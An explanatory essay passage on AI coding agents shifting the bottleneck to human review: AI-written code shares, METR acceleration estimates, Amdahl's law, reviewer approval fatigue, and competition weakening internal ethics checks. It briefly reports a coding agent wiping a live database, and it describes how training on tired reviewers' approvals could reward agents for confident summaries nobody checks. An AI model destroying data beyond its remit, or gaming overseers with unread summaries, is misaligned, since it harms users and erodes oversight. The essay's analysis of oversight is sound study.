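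Much of the additional code may not be worth reading. The essay *Agentic Code Review* discusses data from the analytics firm GitClear, in which developers using AI produced roughly four times as much code but only about 12% more delivered value, so reviewers read about 3.6 times as much code per unit of value. The 12% figure is probably too high, because stronger developers were more likely to be using AI.

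Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Their sources include a 2026 Anthropic post whose title describes its coding agent's "auto mode" as a safer way to skip permissions.

### What teams do about the queue

The simplest response is to accept less code. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. A volunteer project can do this more easily than a company whose rivals keep merging code.

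Companies can also automate some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed code changes before they can be merged. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on claude.ai. The existing checks had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition, but the test does not show how many bugs would get through if people stopped reviewing. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code. Claude may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, since whatever led it to write a bug could also lead it to overlook that bug.

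AI code review is spreading quickly. According to *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub's Copilot had done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold rise in under a year, and an agent took part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub.

Another approach is to reserve human approval for the riskiest changes, as the Pentagon did in an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Other AI-written code goes through the same kinds of review and testing as code that people write, and developers remain accountable for all of it. This works only if someone correctly identifies the critical functions. At Knight Capital, the code that lost $460 million was an old function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

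A company could instead read a random sample. Reading one change in 20 gives a fair estimate of how often the agents make mistakes, but 95% of the faulty changes go through unread. That may be acceptable if each fault does little harm and someone can reverse it. The same reasoning can justify skipping review for a throwaway script, where even a careful check would prevent almost no loss, but not for an agent with access to customers' data. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a live database.

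### How much of the work AI leads

The AI companies' own figures sound similar but count different things.

| Company and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines of code that the company can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision |
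| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute |

The second figure comes from Anthropic's October filing to go public, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The rise from 80% may partly reflect a change in what the company counted. The 80% covered only merged code, and in the spring the company's leaders were already citing a figure of 90% that included scripts and experiments. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had warned that its earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

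Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, rated 26% of work as led by Claude, up from below 1% in February. The figure is closer to a measure of who is in charge than of how much work Claude does, because the other 74% includes work in which Claude did much of the labour while a person led. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and a model may misjudge who led a piece of work.

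Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) said Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily, and the lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

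The two companies may differ less than they appear to in the table. Claude could write 90% of Anthropic's code even with people steering nearly every change, and Anthropic's figure does not measure how often people steer. At Google DeepMind, about 12% of changes needed no human steering or contributions, though someone may still have reviewed them.

METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively credited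 AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. In a separate note, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research.

### Testing Amdahl's law

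Google DeepMind's figures fit Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose all its code changes used to take equal time, and the 12% that no longer need a person now take none. If the other 88% took as long as before, the work would be only 14% faster. In practice, AI also saves time on those changes, but planning, experiments and review can use up much of the time saved.

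Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the law. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work. Even with instant coding, they could finish only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. Either they now write more code per project, or they have found ways to shorten the other work too.

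Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' productivity, under every standard economic model he tried. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In that case, code output can grow much faster than useful results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code without doubling its engineers' productivity, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

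Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress as a whole. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required gain at about fivefold.

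Under Amdahl's law, the underlying disagreement is small. If making staff 40 times faster would only double the pace of progress, their work originally took up 51% of the total time. If making them five times faster is enough to double it, their work took up 63%. A true fourfold gain in staff speed would then make progress 1.6 times faster in the first case and 1.9 times faster in the second. This calculation treats the time spent on everything else, such as waiting for experiments to run, as fixed, though researchers can often design experiments that need less computing.

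In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's estimate compares the company's speed with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's doubling compares it with an earlier period when staff already used some AI.

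*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against a simple prediction that human review will soon delay all further progress. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the finding.

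People may also need to spend less time on the work as models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, and a computer could score the result. Deciding whether the task was worth doing would have been harder to speed up.

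Outside the AI companies, the bottleneck does seem to be moving towards checking. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, enough to do about 20% more in a 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Anthropic has the same problem, with far more ideas and new tools than its staff can pursue. The surveyed scientists can't clear their backlog by dropping an approval step, because the hypotheses still have to be tested.

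### How overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents, like Bainbridge's plant operators, gradually lose the skills they need for the job. An agent's user has to follow its plan, choice of tools and reasoning, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read. The user also wants to get their own work done, which gives them a reason to click "approve".

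Experienced developers overseeing coding agents tended to trust that an agent would follow its plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Other developers reported losing familiarity with the code they had to review, until even simple faults became hard to fix. Outside programming, one study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

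This position paper draws on existing studies and does not follow reviewers over months to see how many errors they miss. Essay writing is also quite unlike code review. The case for fatigue and misplaced trust is strong, but the claim that oversight permanently damages skill needs better evidence.

The paper also describes how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without reading further, training may reward agents for writing them, even if nobody intends this.

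Many proposed remedies deliberately slow the reviewer down. A reviewer might have to record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies save the reviewer's attention, for example by letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together. Employers could also rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume.

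Perhaps the most useful proposal is for a company to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers find. If they find five of 50, they are catching about 10% of such errors. Few companies know their reviewers' catch rate, although they need it to work out what a check is worth. A company with a low rate could retrain its reviewers or give them less to read. If nothing raises the rate enough to cover the cost of review, the result could also justify removing the reviewers.

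Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They respond that these help but require the attention that long supervision wears away. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven, and add that training on human preferences cannot produce such AI if the people giving the feedback prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

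They say less about competition, which may be the greatest obstacle to their remedies. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that adds pauses, rotations and unaided practice also has to pay for them, while a rival can leave them out and still advertise that it keeps a human in the loop.

### Competition and internal review

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked at whether competition weakens another kind of internal check, the ethics and safety teams at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He used company policies, public statements, news reports and academic work to assess each company's ethics structures, how much authority they had, how strong the competitive pressure was, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened as a result.

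All four companies had visible ethics teams, but Frimpong concludes that the teams mostly advised and seldom had the power to change an important decision when the company was in a hurry. He calls this "ethics suppression" and attributes it to incentives and deadlines more than to open hostility. His examples include the resignations of safety researchers at OpenAI and Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell is also lead author on the paper about overseeing agents. He found much less visible conflict at Microsoft.

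The study cannot show that competition caused any of this. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics, so he was bound to find both, and he did not compare them with companies under little pressure. He worked alone, without interviews or internal records, and acknowledges that another researcher might have stressed different events. The pattern he describes resembles nominal approval, though advisers whom managers can ignore never had a formal approval role.

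Anthropic attributes its review bottleneck to the volume of code and does not say that rivals forced it to automate reviews. It is more direct about how competition affects the overall pace of AI development. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and argues that a company stopping alone would mainly change who is in front. The two payment companies in the earlier example reasoned the same way.

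The first condition holds for companies building the most advanced AI, since releasing a better model sooner attracts customers and investment. The second holds for code review but less often for research, where an experiment may occupy expensive computers for days. The third depends on the change. A broken internal tool sets the company back a few hours, while a change that could take down its main product is worth having a person approve. A flaw in how a model behaves differs from both because much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. On the fourth, no rule requires every AI company to have a person approve its code, and the Pentagon's instruction covers only the department's own software.

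Even companies that wanted to keep human review would struggle to tell whether their rivals were keeping it. Anthropic's September proposal would help, because it includes a measure of how well people oversee AI agents' actions. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit would check such figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why outsiders are useful. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.
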